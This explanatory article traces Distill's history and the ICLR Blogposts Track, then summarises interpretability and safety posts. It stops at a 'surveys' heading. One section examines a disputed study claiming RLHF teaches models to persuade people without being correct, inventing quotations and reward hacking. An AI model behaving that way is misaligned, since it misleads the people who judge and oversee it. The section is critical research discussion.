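# Venues for explanatory machine learning writing after Distill

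## Distill, its aims and its 2021 hiatus

Distill was a peer-reviewed online machine learning journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. Its articles were web pages, often with interactive figures, while other journals and conferences in the field published PDFs. Many were explanatory articles, which mainly contribute a clearer account of an existing idea or result rather than a new method or a better score. Such writing already had a large audience on blogs but brought its authors little academic credit, and Distill's founders wanted to change that. Since the journal stopped taking submissions in July 2021, several other venues have taken on parts of its work.

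Shan Carter and Chris Olah, both then at the AI research team Google Brain, formally launched *Distill* on 20 March 2017, after it had operated informally for some months. Carter and Olah (2017) wrote in *Distill* that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but none devoted to explanation and interactive work. They named the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind and the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator among their collaborators. Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualisation, joined them as an editor in 2018. The editors were unpaid.

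### Research debt

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) sets out the reasoning behind the journal. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the trouble that quickly written code causes later. The essay argues that researchers build up a similar debt when they publish results without working out how best to explain them, leaving later readers to struggle through the originals. It lists four forms of this debt: poor exposition, ideas that nobody has properly digested, bad abstractions and notation, and noise, meaning the large number of papers competing for a researcher's attention. *Distillation and Pedagogy*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces the list.

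An author explains an idea once, but each reader has to work to understand it, so the total work grows with the audience. A little more effort by the author can therefore save readers a lot of work. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each reader one second saves about 28 hours in total (the essay rounds this up to 30).

In Olah and Carter's experience, many people wanted to do explanatory work but could not build a career on it, because colleagues did not see it as a real research contribution. They thought a more cynical explanation for the shortage, that researchers gain by making their results look difficult, was a minor factor. Olah's (2017) own tutorials often felt "illegitimate" to him, although readers had opened them more than two million times and some university courses used them. He expected a journal to legitimise such work. The case for founding one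 was that if lack of recognition was holding explanation back, a recognised venue should encourage it. That case relied heavily on the testimony of two people who were unusually good at explanation and wanted more of it.

### An article in the Distill form

Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, dealt with a standard technique for training models. Gradient descent, the basic method, reduces a model's error f by moving its parameters w a small step in the direction in which the error falls fastest:

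w ← w − α∇f(w)

Here α is the step-size. Momentum adds a short memory of earlier steps:

z ← βz + ∇f(w), then w ← w − αz

The article opens with a contour map of an error landscape and two sliders, one for α and one for β. Setting β to zero gives plain gradient descent. Dragging a slider redraws the path towards the minimum, which sometimes advances slowly and sometimes overshoots repeatedly. The article is therefore an explorable explanation ("explorable" for short), a text with figures or numbers that readers can change to test what the author says.

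Goh then derives what the sliders show. On a simple bowl-shaped function, the error splits into independent components. Each step of gradient descent multiplies component i by 1 − αλᵢ, where α is the step size and λᵢ is the bowl's curvature in that direction. The component that shrinks most slowly determines the overall rate of convergence. Let κ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With the best settings, the long-run factor per step is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent and (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) with momentum. One of the figures uses curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, so κ is 100 and the two factors are about 0.98 and 0.82. Reducing the distance from the minimum to a hundredth of its initial value then takes roughly 230 steps without momentum and 23 with it.

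Specialists in optimisation already knew this mathematics, but practitioners often did not. Explaining it nevertheless involved some discovery. According to the editors' report on their first year, Distill (2018), Goh found gaps in his own thinking as he turned his mental picture into a working figure.

The acknowledgements also credit Carter with completely redesigning many of the interactive figures and Olah with editing everything from the structure of the text to the alignment of the equations. An anonymous reviewer found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript, and a reader later found a mistake in an equation.

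### What authors received, and what it cost

Distill articles were peer-reviewed, had a DOI (a permanent identifier that other papers can cite), and appeared in Google Scholar, which many academics use to count citations. Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, wrote in *Distill* that these conventional features help authors get academic credit. Distill was also a neutral venue. Posts on a personal blog tend to credit its owner, and posts on a company blog tend to leave out collaborators from elsewhere, whereas a Distill article listed its authors and their affiliations at the top, like an ordinary paper.

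Distill's review process had three stages, described in its guide for authors. An editor first judged whether the submission was a fit, which took one to four weeks. Outside reviewers then gave detailed comments over one to three months. After publication, readers could still raise problems. All of this took place on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, and the reviews of published articles became public.

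According to the same guide, authors should expect to spend 100 hours or more on each article. Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, recalled deleting everything and starting again a couple of times, though he thought the process had made him a better researcher. Few researchers could design interactive figures, so in the early years the editors taught them or did part of the work themselves, spending 20 to 80 hours per article. By August 2018 the editors were badly over capacity and dropped the policy of mentoring authors, although the 2021 essay shows that much mentoring continued.

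At that point Distill had published 12 papers, with over a million readers and an average of 23 citations each. The editors cautioned against comparing that average with those of larger journals, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only high-impact papers.

Outsiders worried instead about how concentrated Distill's authorship was. *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, reported that 21 of the 26 authors on Distill's first ten articles worked at Google and that 12 of the 26 had been editors of the journal. Authorship was concentrated, but the second figure counts authorships, not people. Olah accounts for six of the twelve, Carter for five and Satyanarayan for one, and Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article appeared. Later in the summer of 2018, the editors adopted new procedures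 for bringing in an independent acting editor when one of them had a conflict of interest.

### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break, which they said they might extend indefinitely, and explained why in an essay, Distill (2021). They no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support this kind of work. They thought that liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones were not swayed by Distill's status as a journal. In their view, the main obstacle for authors was the labour and rare mix of scientific and design skill that an article required, rather than the lack of a venue. Running a journal also brought their aims into conflict. They coached authors whom they might then have to reject, and publishing their own articles, which they considered some of the best things about Distill, looked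 like favouritism. Volunteers burned out, reviews slowed down, and the editors feared that a half-hearted Distill would discourage someone else from doing the job better. They chose to preserve the journal as it was rather than hand it on. For most articles they recommended self-publication, on standalone websites built with Distill's free page template or perhaps one day on a shared server for web articles.

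The break became indefinite, though Distill published two articles on graph neural networks after announcing it. It is less certain how far the editors' diagnosis applies to other venues. Their own 2018 figures and authors' reports support their account of the workload well. Their claim about institutions is an impression, and they cited no survey of hiring or promotion committees. The journal's small output also does not show that few people were writing explanations. Distill rejected good articles as a matter of policy, and its prize for explanatory work drew 59 entries when the journal had published a dozen papers.

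If the editors were right, a new venue that offers only recognition will attract few more articles, and one that makes the work easier or requires less of it should do better. Distill's successors have in effect been testing this since 2021.

### Four questions for a successor

Distill bundled together several services that need not come from the same place. Four questions separate them.

1. Does the venue reward explanation without a new result? Distill did so explicitly. Its worksheet for reviewers, in which Distill set out the scoring, counted "better or different explanations" as research contributions and gave separate marks for writing, diagrams and readability.

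2. Does it support interactive pages? Distill's authors wrote in HTML, the language of web pages, and the interactive page was the publication itself. A venue that accepts only PDFs leaves the author to host the live version elsewhere, and often to write a second, conventional paper to go with it. It also matters whether anyone helps to build the figures.

3. Does it review? Some venues rely on desk rejection, an editor's refusal of a submission before it goes to reviewers, for much of their filtering. Many use double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names, and many machine learning venues receive submissions and run their reviews on a website called OpenReview. Distill used neither: it worked through GitHub, and one of the two reviewers of the momentum article signed his name.

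4. Does it give a citable publication? The strongest kind is archival publication: a permanent, citable version of record, which normally bars publishing the same work in another journal or conference. Distill insisted on this rule because it wanted universities to treat its articles as primary research publications. The rule has a cost for authors, who cannot use the same material for a conference paper, and a venue without it may for that reason be easier to write for.

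### Counting interpretability and safety

Distill is often associated with interpretability, research into what a trained model represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Research aimed at finding the actual computation is usually called mechanistic interpretability. For example, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, paired the units inside an image classifier with pictures of what each unit detects, so a reader could see that a detector for floppy ears had helped the network to recognise a Labrador. AI safety is research on preventing harmful or unintended behaviour of AI systems, and it includes alignment, the work of giving systems the intended goals.

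For all comparisons between venues, an item counts as interpretability if its main subject is a model's internals, and as safety if its main subject is misbehaviour, oversight or alignment. Borderline items go on a separate list. Authors with an earlier record in either field are noted even when the item is about something else, because a venue may attract people from a field without publishing work in it.

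Distill's front page lists 32 entries, two of which are editorial notices. The baseline count below covers the other 30 and is based on their titles and one-line descriptions.

| | Clear cases | Borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7: *Feature Visualization*; *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*; *Activation Atlas*; *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*; the *Circuits* thread; *Understanding RL Vision*; *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | 5: articles on the "grand tour" of neural networks, feature attribution baselines, image parameterizations, interfaces that augment human intelligence, and a handwriting model |
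| Safety | 1: *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* | 1: a discussion of adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them) |

The table counts the *Circuits* thread, a series of linked articles on reverse engineering a neural network, as one entry, so it understates the volume of interpretability work. It also doesn't show how few people produced that work. Olah is an author of six of the seven clear interpretability entries, all but *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*. A later venue with a smaller share of interpretability work may therefore differ from Distill mainly in not having him as an editor.

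## How the ICLR Blogposts Track works

In September 2021, two months after Distill's editors announced their break, five researchers set out a plan for publishing blog posts at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences. They became the first chairs of its blog post track, which opened with the 2022 conference and has run every year since, most recently in April 2026.

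### The organisers' argument

In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues start from the observation that conference reviewing is highly competitive and noisy, so chance plays a large part in which papers get in. This gives researchers a reason to oversell their results, which slows the field down. There are also so many papers that it has become hard to keep track of them.

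Blog posts could help with both problems, since a post can discuss a published paper's limitations openly or pull out its main idea. But posts count for little in a career. The chairs observed that only a minority of researchers keep an active blog, and that many of these are already well established or work for companies whose designers and writers polish the posts. Other researchers are busy publishing papers. The chairs proposed making posts more like publications by having them peer reviewed and attaching the conference's name. A track would also suit people who want to write a single post and would never build their own readership. The chairs cited as a model Nicolas Bourbaki, the shared pseudonym of French mathematicians who wrote a series of textbooks because there were no up-to-date ones.

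This reasoning is close to Olah and Carter's reasons for founding Distill, and it has the same weakness. The chairs cited published work on the flaws of conference reviewing, but they supported the claim that lack of recognition was holding bloggers back with only their own observation. Distill's editors had just moved away from that claim and were putting more weight on the labour involved.

The two groups agreed about labour. The chairs wanted to avoid "heavily engineered, professionally-made" posts, and cited Distill's guideline of 100 hours or more as an example of what they did not want. Because the track both offered recognition and asked for less work, it is hard to tell from its results which of the two attracted authors.

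The chairs also objected that a journal like Distill, with no tie to a big conference, would reach only people who already read blogs, and they thought a conference track would better fit the pace of the field. They described Distill as a place for making new research accessible, whereas they wanted researchers to revisit other people's work. That contrast is overdrawn, since Distill also published explanations of known results, such as Goh's article on momentum. However, the rule that authors must write about somebody else's paper was new. In the ML Retrospectives workshops of 2019 and 2020, researchers had looked back critically on their own papers.

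Such a rule invites attacks on rivals. The chairs relied mainly on publicity to deter them, since bloggers would have to make any bad-faith argument in public. As a further safeguard, ICLR's 2022 call let the discussed paper's authors comment on OpenReview alongside the reviewers and point out anything the blogger had missed, such as material in an appendix.

### From draft to poster session

In the first edition, authors worked in a private copy of the track's website and submitted it as a ZIP file through OpenReview. Many posts needed reworking once the organisers put them online. Since 2023, authors have had to get the page working before review begins. ICLR's 2026 submission guide explains the current procedure, and the 2026 call gives the dates.

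1. The author copies the track's repository, the collection of files from which GitHub builds the website. They write the post in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, links and emphasis. Images, interactive figures and the bibliography go into set places under the post's name, and the author field reads "Anonymous".
2. The author previews the page on their own computer, using a software package that ICLR recommends.
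3. The author opens a pull request, which is GitHub's way of proposing changes to someone else's repository. One automatic check rejects the request if the author has altered any file outside the permitted places. A second process builds the page, puts it at a public address and writes that address in a comment.
4. The author enters the post's name and address on OpenReview. The deadline for the 2026 conference was 7 December 2025.
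5. Reviewers read the live page and write their reviews on OpenReview.
6. The organisers announce their decisions. The date for 2026 was 21 February, eleven weeks after the deadline.
7. Authors of accepted posts put their names back, and the organisers merge the pull requests into the main repository. They set 15 March for this in 2026.
8. Authors can present the post as a poster at the conference. The 2026 programme spread these posters over sessions on three days in April.

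Reviewers judge the quality and novelty of a post's content, including clear and instructive exposition, new theoretical or practical insights, and reproductions or extensions of experiments. These criteria have changed little, and ICLR's 2025 call repeats the wording of the original proposal. A post can therefore succeed on its explanation, as a Distill article could. For the first edition, the chairs also planned to favour posts that reused less text and fewer results from the original paper, and they asked each submission's main contact to join a reserve pool of reviewers.

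Eleven weeks is within the range that Distill quoted to its authors, but authors in the ICLR track know the date in advance. The schedule also limits revisions. In 2026, authors had about three weeks between the decision and the final version, which was enough for corrections but hardly enough for the complete rewrites that Greydanus described at Distill.

### How far anonymity holds

GitHub keeps a public record of which account opened each pull request and who made each change. A reviewer could often use this record to identify a post's author. ICLR asks reviewers to read only the live page and not to look at the repository's logs or closed pull requests, so the author's anonymity depends on reviewers following that request.

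The rules were stricter in 2022, when the organisers rejected any submission whose author had not kept the working copy private. A year later they stopped requiring full anonymity, to spare themselves and the authors the late repairs. In ICLR's *Call for blogposts* for 2023, the organisers defended the new arrangement as no less double-blind than scoring papers already posted as preprints, which machine learning reviewers very often do. Authors who want full anonymity can open a new GitHub account with no identifying information and use it only for the track.

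The comparison is fair for a determined reviewer, who can usually find a preprint's authors through a web search too. But researchers choose whether to post a preprint, whereas the track requires everyone to open a public pull request, and an author who wants protection has to take the extra step. Closed requests also remain visible, so readers can later connect a rejected draft with the account that submitted it. This hardly matters for an introductory tutorial, but it might deter a junior researcher from criticising a senior researcher's work.

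### How the call has changed

In 2022 authors had to write about a paper that had appeared at ICLR, preferably in the previous year. They could not choose a paper by anyone at their own institution or by anyone they had worked with in the past three years. The organisers also asked them not to pass a value judgement on the paper.

The 2023 call still restricted posts to ICLR papers, but it required authors to declare conflicts of interest instead of banning them. If an author declares a conflict, reviewers judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. The 2024 call opened the track to recent work from any leading venue and gave nine examples, including ICML and NeurIPS. It also explicitly allowed authors to cover their own papers if they declared the conflict and did not write purely to advertise. ICLR's website for the 2024 track omitted the word "purely", so an author who read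 only that version could have concluded that they were not allowed to cover their own papers.

The largest change came with the 2025 conference, when the organisers stopped requiring a published paper as the subject. They invited five kinds of post:

- reviews of past work, including its shortcomings
- new perspectives on existing concepts or techniques
- discussions of important issues such as reproducibility
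- analyses of the effects of recent AI on society
- research ideas that the author tried and that did not work out

The 2026 call has the same list and rules out politically motivated posts. The invitation to write about failed ideas comes closest to addressing the founders' complaint about overselling, because it lets researchers get credit for results they might otherwise have to exaggerate or leave unpublished.

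The wider call also allows posts that are mainly new research. One entry in *BlogTrack 2026*, ICLR's list of that year's blog posters, presents a new recipe for training small reasoning models and claims state-of-the-art scores for it. The 2022 rules did not provide for such posts. Counting the track's posts since 2025 therefore no longer gives the number of explanatory articles.

No call for 2027 blog posts seems to have appeared by early October 2026. On 30 July, ICLR's 2027 home page had only the call for papers, and ICLR has since invited proposals for workshops in San Francisco. This is only weak evidence that the track has ended, because its last three deadlines fell between 22 November and 17 December, and a call could still come in time for the usual schedule.

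### Submissions and acceptance rates

Official figures for both submissions and acceptances exist for two of the five editions.

| Conference year | Submissions | Accepted posts | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 60 | 20 | about a third |
| 2023 | not stated | not stated | unknown |
| 2024 | not stated | not stated | unknown |
| 2025 | 96 | 48 or 49 | 50% or 51% |
| 2026 | not stated | 56 or 58 | unknown |

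The 2022 figures come from ICLR's website for the 2023 track. The list of accepted posts on ICLR's original track website has 21 entries because it includes one the chairs invited from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The organisers gave no totals for 2023 or 2024 in their calls, and on later versions of the track's website they described both editions only as "very successful".

For 2025, the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2025) lists 49 blog posters from 96 submissions, while ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* gives 48 accepted posts. The 2026 programme has 58 posts. The track's own list (ICLR, 2026) had 56 on 9 April and lacked "Discretisation invariance" and "Generative AI Archaeology". Neither 2026 list includes the number of submissions, so readers cannot calculate an acceptance rate from them.

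In 2025 the main conference accepted 32% of its submissions, a lower rate than the blog track's. The comparison is rough because withdrawn submissions can change acceptance rates considerably. According to ICLR's retrospective on the review process (ICLR, 2026), the main conference accepted 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions in 2026. Authors withdrew more than 5,000 of these, and the conference accepted 39% of the papers that stayed in until a decision. ICLR does not specify whether the 96 blog submissions include withdrawn ones. A higher acceptance rate also does not prove a lower standard, since different people may submit to the two tracks.

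The track has published far more than Distill did. Its 2025 edition alone produced more posts than the 30 articles on Distill's front page, although a typical Distill article took much more work. The track is tiny compared with the main conference, which accepted 5,355 papers in 2026, about 92 for every blog post. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of accepted posts rose by less than 20%, while the number of accepted papers rose by 45%.

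### Citation and archival status

Under the 2022 call, accepted posts count as "proceedings of the blog post ICLR track". The call also included a reference in BibTeX, the format most machine learning researchers use to store citations. The reference lists a post as a conference paper in a volume titled "ICLR Blog Track" and identifies it by its web address. The page template still has a place for a BibTeX citation at the end of each post. Authors can therefore list a post as a peer-reviewed publication in the track's proceedings, but not in those of the main conference.

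It is less clear whether a post is fully archival. The organisers did not repeat the statement about proceedings in the calls from 2023 to 2026. None of the five calls includes a promise of a DOI or a clear rule on whether an author may publish the same material again in a journal or at a conference. Distill was explicit on both points. An author who hopes to turn a post into a paper would have to ask the track's chairs and the other venue.

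The founders predicted that ICLR's endorsement would make the format more widely recognised. ICLR's website for the 2026 track still has their 2021 text almost word for word, including the complaint that blog posts lack recognition, with no evidence on whether four editions had changed that. The track does give authors some visible recognition. In 2025 the organisers named a best post and two runners-up, and authors could show their work at a conference with about 11,000 participants. But the organisers had promised a place in the main poster session in their call, and then announced sessions of "Affinity Posters". The conference's fact sheet also listed the blog posters under affinity events, together with the social gatherings. This suggests that ICLR still treated the posts as separate from its main programme.

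### Distill's page without Distill's editors

The track provides three of Distill's services: peer review, a citation and a finished web page. The page looks like Distill's because the track's website uses al-folio, a free template for academic sites, and the settings at the top of each post include the line "layout: distill". ICLR's sample post still includes Distill's explanation of why it chose numbered citations. Readers can hover over a citation to see the full reference, and authors can add footnotes, equations and highlighted code.

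The template also supports interactive figures. An author exports the figure as an HTML file, saves it in the post's folder and adds a short piece of code where it should appear. The sample post includes an interactive map as an example. An author doesn't need a web server or much knowledge of web design. The track's repository comes close to the shared server that Distill's editors had hoped for, at least for posts that pass review.

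The organisers give mixed advice to authors who want more control over their pages. In 2022 they accepted only Markdown. They now also accept posts written entirely in HTML. In their sample post they recommend HTML to anyone who has trouble with Markdown, but in the submission guide they warn that they do not officially support it and that authors use it at their own risk. In the 2026 call they still state a preference for "ideas and clear writing rather than dynamic visualizations". Some posts are interactive anyway, including a 2026 survey of AI agents that operate computers.

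The main thing the track lacks is editorial and design help like that which Carter and Olah gave Goh's article. Its organisers offer an email address for questions about content and a GitHub page for technical faults. Reviewers comment on a draft but are not required to improve it. ICLR would host a figure like Goh's sliders, but the author would have to design and program it alone.

This omission follows from the founders' plan, and it probably explains much of the track's output. Mentoring helped exhaust Distill's volunteers, whereas five chairs could run the 2025 edition because authors and reviewers did most of the work. As a result, the quality of an explanation depends almost entirely on the author's existing skill. An editor might, for example, have influenced the posts' length. The 56 posts on the track's 2026 list have estimated reading times of 12 to 84 minutes, with a median of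 30.

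## Interpretability and safety posts in the ICLR track

About one in eight posts in the track's 2025 and 2026 editions is clearly about interpretability or AI safety. The others cover topics across machine learning, from diffusion models to valuing AI agents in company accounts. The table below uses the same rule as the count of Distill's 30 entries, and both rely mainly on titles and short descriptions.

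| Conference year | Posts counted | Interpretability | Safety | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none of 20 | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| 2023 | all 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 10 of 22 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2025 | 47 of 48 or 49 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2026 | all 58 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

ICLR (2023) listed 11 accepted posts on that year's website, and ICLR (2024) announced 22 a year later. The 2024 row covers fewer than half of that year's posts, so its figures are minimums. These are the 14 clear cases:

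| Year | Post | Field | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Understanding in-context learning in transformers* | Interpretability | Explanation |
| 2025 | *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* | Interpretability | Criticism |
| 2025 | *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* | Interpretability | Criticism |
| 2025 | *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* | Interpretability | Survey |
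| 2025 | *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* | Interpretability | Explanation |
| 2025 | *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* | Interpretability | New results |
| 2025 | *Do not write that jailbreak paper* | Safety | Criticism |
| 2026 | *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* | Interpretability | Criticism |
| 2026 | *How To Open the Black Box* | Interpretability | Survey |
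| 2026 | *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* | Interpretability | New results |
| 2026 | *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* | Safety | Criticism |
| 2026 | *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* | Safety | Survey |
| 2026 | *An Overview of Subliminal Learning* | Safety | Survey |
| 2026 | *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* | Safety | New results |

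The borderline posts mostly deal with neighbouring subjects. In 2023 they were *Thinking Like Transformers* and a post on data poisoning. Two of the 2024 posts cover reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. RLHF is an alignment technique, but these posts are about engineering. In one of them, included in ICLR's *Blog Track Session 4*, Huang, Liu and von Werra rebuild OpenAI's first RLHF code from 2019 with current tools. The other two 2024 posts cover adversarial training and a model for tabular data.

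The 2025 list consists of posts on visualising training, evidence in AI policy, human-like chatbots and protecting images from AI editing. The 2026 list consists of posts on artistic style, adversarial attacks, reasoning in the user's language, inferring a model's numerical precision from its outputs, and "Generative AI Archaeology". Both lists exclude studies of a single architectural component, such as a method of encoding word positions.

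Seven of Distill's 30 entries (23%) were clearly about interpretability, compared with 8 of the 105 ICLR track posts counted for 2025 and 2026 (8%). The track has still published slightly more such pieces in two editions than Distill did in its lifetime, although a Distill entry could be far larger, as the *Circuits* thread was.

Criticism is as common as explanation in these posts, and three of the interpretability posts dispute other people's findings on similar grounds. ICLR's 2025 list describes two of them, and the third is by Andy Arditi. Researchers often conclude that a behaviour is located in one part of a model because editing that part changes the behaviour. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* reports that the best possible edits at randomly chosen places can work as well as retraining the whole model. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry*, ICLR's runner-up for best post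 of 2025, examines geometric patterns that seemed to reflect relations between concepts. It reports that the same patterns appear where no such relation should exist, because they arise trivially in spaces with many dimensions.

### Arditi on maps inside a language model

Park and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 words such as "apple", "bird" and "math" on a 4×4 grid, in positions unrelated to their meanings. They then took a random walk on the grid, moving each time to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and gave only the resulting sequence of words to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They measured its accuracy at each step as the total probability it gave to words that were valid next moves.

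*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) first reproduces the two main results. Accuracy rose to about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Arditi also averaged the model's internal activations for each word over the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a recognisable picture of the grid.

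Park and colleagues thought the model solves the task partly by rearranging its representations to match the grid and then using them to predict the next word. Part of their evidence was that the representations settled into the grid's structure shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly.

Arditi proposed that the model uses induction circuits, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the components that move information between positions in a text. Suppose "bird" follows "apple" early in a sequence. A previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the model's representation of "bird". When "apple" appears again, an induction head uses that information to find "bird" and raises its probability as the next word. In a random walk on a grid, any word that has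 followed "apple" must be its neighbour, so repeating an earlier pair always gives a valid move. After a long enough walk, the model has seen all of a word's neighbours follow it and can divide the probability among them.

To find the relevant heads, Arditi fed the model 32 random tokens (words or parts of words) and then the same 32 again. He ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern. He then ablated the highest-ranked heads, meaning he set their outputs to zero, and ran the grid task again.

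| Heads switched off | Accuracy on the grid task |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads, excluding the top-ranked ones | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

These results show that both kinds of head matter a great deal for the task, but not that induction circuits alone produce the model's accuracy. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.2, and accuracy stayed above that in every condition. It also kept improving as the walk went on with the induction heads turned off. Lower-ranked induction heads or another mechanism could explain this.

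The picture of the grid still needed an explanation. Arditi suggested that previous-token heads produce it as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word to the current one, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of "apple" becomes "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours. In his simplified model, each word i starts with a random vector eᵢ, and one step of mixing replaces it with

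eᵢ + (the average of eⱼ over all neighbours j of i)

A grid with only four words shows why this works. Call the corners A, B, C and D in order around a square, and use the same letters for their starting vectors. Long random vectors are almost at right angles to each other and almost equal in length, so take that to be exact and set the length to 1. Every pair of words is then √2 apart, and the distances contain no trace of the square. Mixing gives:

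- A′ = A + (B + D)/2
- B′ = B + (A + C)/2
- C′ = C + (B + D)/2
- D′ = D + (A + C)/2

The opposite corners A and C have the same neighbours, so the mixture cancels in A′ − C′, which equals A − C, and the distance is still √2. For the adjacent corners A and B, A′ − B′ equals (A − B − C + D)/2, which has length 1. The new points have sides of 1 and diagonals of √2, and they lie in one plane because A′ + C′ equals B′ + D′, so they form an exact square.

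On a larger grid, mixing shrinks differences that alternate from one word to the next and preserves those that change gradually, such as left to right or top to bottom. PCA then picks out the gradual differences. Arditi started with random vectors of 4,096 numbers for the 4×4 grid, and one step of mixing produced a clear picture of the grid.

He also found signs of mixing in the real model. When "math" came after "plane", its activation tended to lie between the averages for the two words, and other pairs behaved the same way. Switching off the top 32 previous-token heads broke up the picture of the grid, whereas switching off the top 32 induction heads left the picture intact but lowered accuracy to 0.40, so the picture alone is not enough for good predictions.

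Showing that the grid picture plays no part is harder. Previous-token heads feed the induction circuit and also do the mixing, so removing them disrupts both processes. A decisive test would distort the picture while leaving the circuit working, and Arditi did not attempt one. He did acknowledge that real heads transform the information they copy, whereas his model simply adds it, and that previous-token heads are active from the first words of the walk, yet the grid becomes visible only much later. The timing that Park and colleagues relied on is therefore still unexplained.

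In a Substack post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome has since replicated the main finding and tried to reconcile the two accounts. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model random walks that mixed two competing graphs. They found that at intermediate mixtures the model represented both graphs at once along separate directions, and concluded that neither copying local transitions nor tracking the overall structure is sufficient by itself.

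### A dispute over models that mislead people

The second post examines a claim by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that ordinary RLHF can make a model better at convincing people that it is right without making it right more often. They called this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because developers do not aim for it. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset and to programming problems from the APPS dataset. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025.

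Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had planned to build on this work. They accept that optimising for human approval can reward deception, but argue that the experiment provides little evidence of how often standard training produces it, because of what they consider serious bugs in the code.

Chandna and colleagues first noticed that their retrained models gave the same letter for about 98% of the story questions. Even the checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had supplied as a starting point gave "B" 88.5% of the time. The code was cutting each story to 482 tokens. Llama 2, the model in the original experiment, can process 4,096, and whole stories are often longer than that. When Chandna and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough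 information to answer the questions.

The reward model, which scores answers during training, had a similar problem. It received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but no part of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. Training this way can teach a model to argue persuasively and even invent quotations, but not to answer most questions correctly.

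In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect this limit encouraged dense programs that people found hard to check. They did not retrain a model on this task.

They ran a corrected version of one story experiment, the one in which the reward model had learned from general human preferences. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the full story to both the trained model and the reward model, and had the trained model reason step by step before answering. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right 50% of the time.

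| Setup | Accuracy before RLHF | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected experiment | 49% | 72% |

Reward rose in both setups. In the original one, accuracy fell slightly as reward rose, a pattern known as reward hacking, while in the corrected one accuracy improved a lot.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept Llama 3.1 and the other changes but left out the story text again, as in the original simulation. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had stopped the model from learning. But the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts their summary, which attributes the hacking in the original simulation "entirely" to the missing text. The change of model or the step-by-step reasoning must have mattered too, but they did not test the two separately. Each run took eight high-end processors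 about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain with the other reward model, which Wen and colleagues had built specifically for the story questions. They argue that this model would lack the same information, which is plausible because it was not given the stories either.

The LessWrong version of the post, dated 1 December 2025, includes a reply from members of the original paper's team. They said that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies without a leading laboratory's budget may face the same limitation. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate human judges who have no time to check a long source. They also cited earlier debate experiments in which judges could not read the whole story. They stood by their claim and said they see intentionality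 as a spectrum.

Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in the debate experiments had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the withheld story. The reply is more convincing about the judge than about the trained model, because people often assess answers without reading every source, but a developer would have little reason to train a model on questions it can't answer. Since Wen and colleagues presented their pipeline as standard, the paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests: RLHF can teach a model to mislead when neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to find the truth.

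The track's version of the post mentions parts of this reply but leaves out the section the original authors wrote, which is available in full only on LessWrong.

### The surveys

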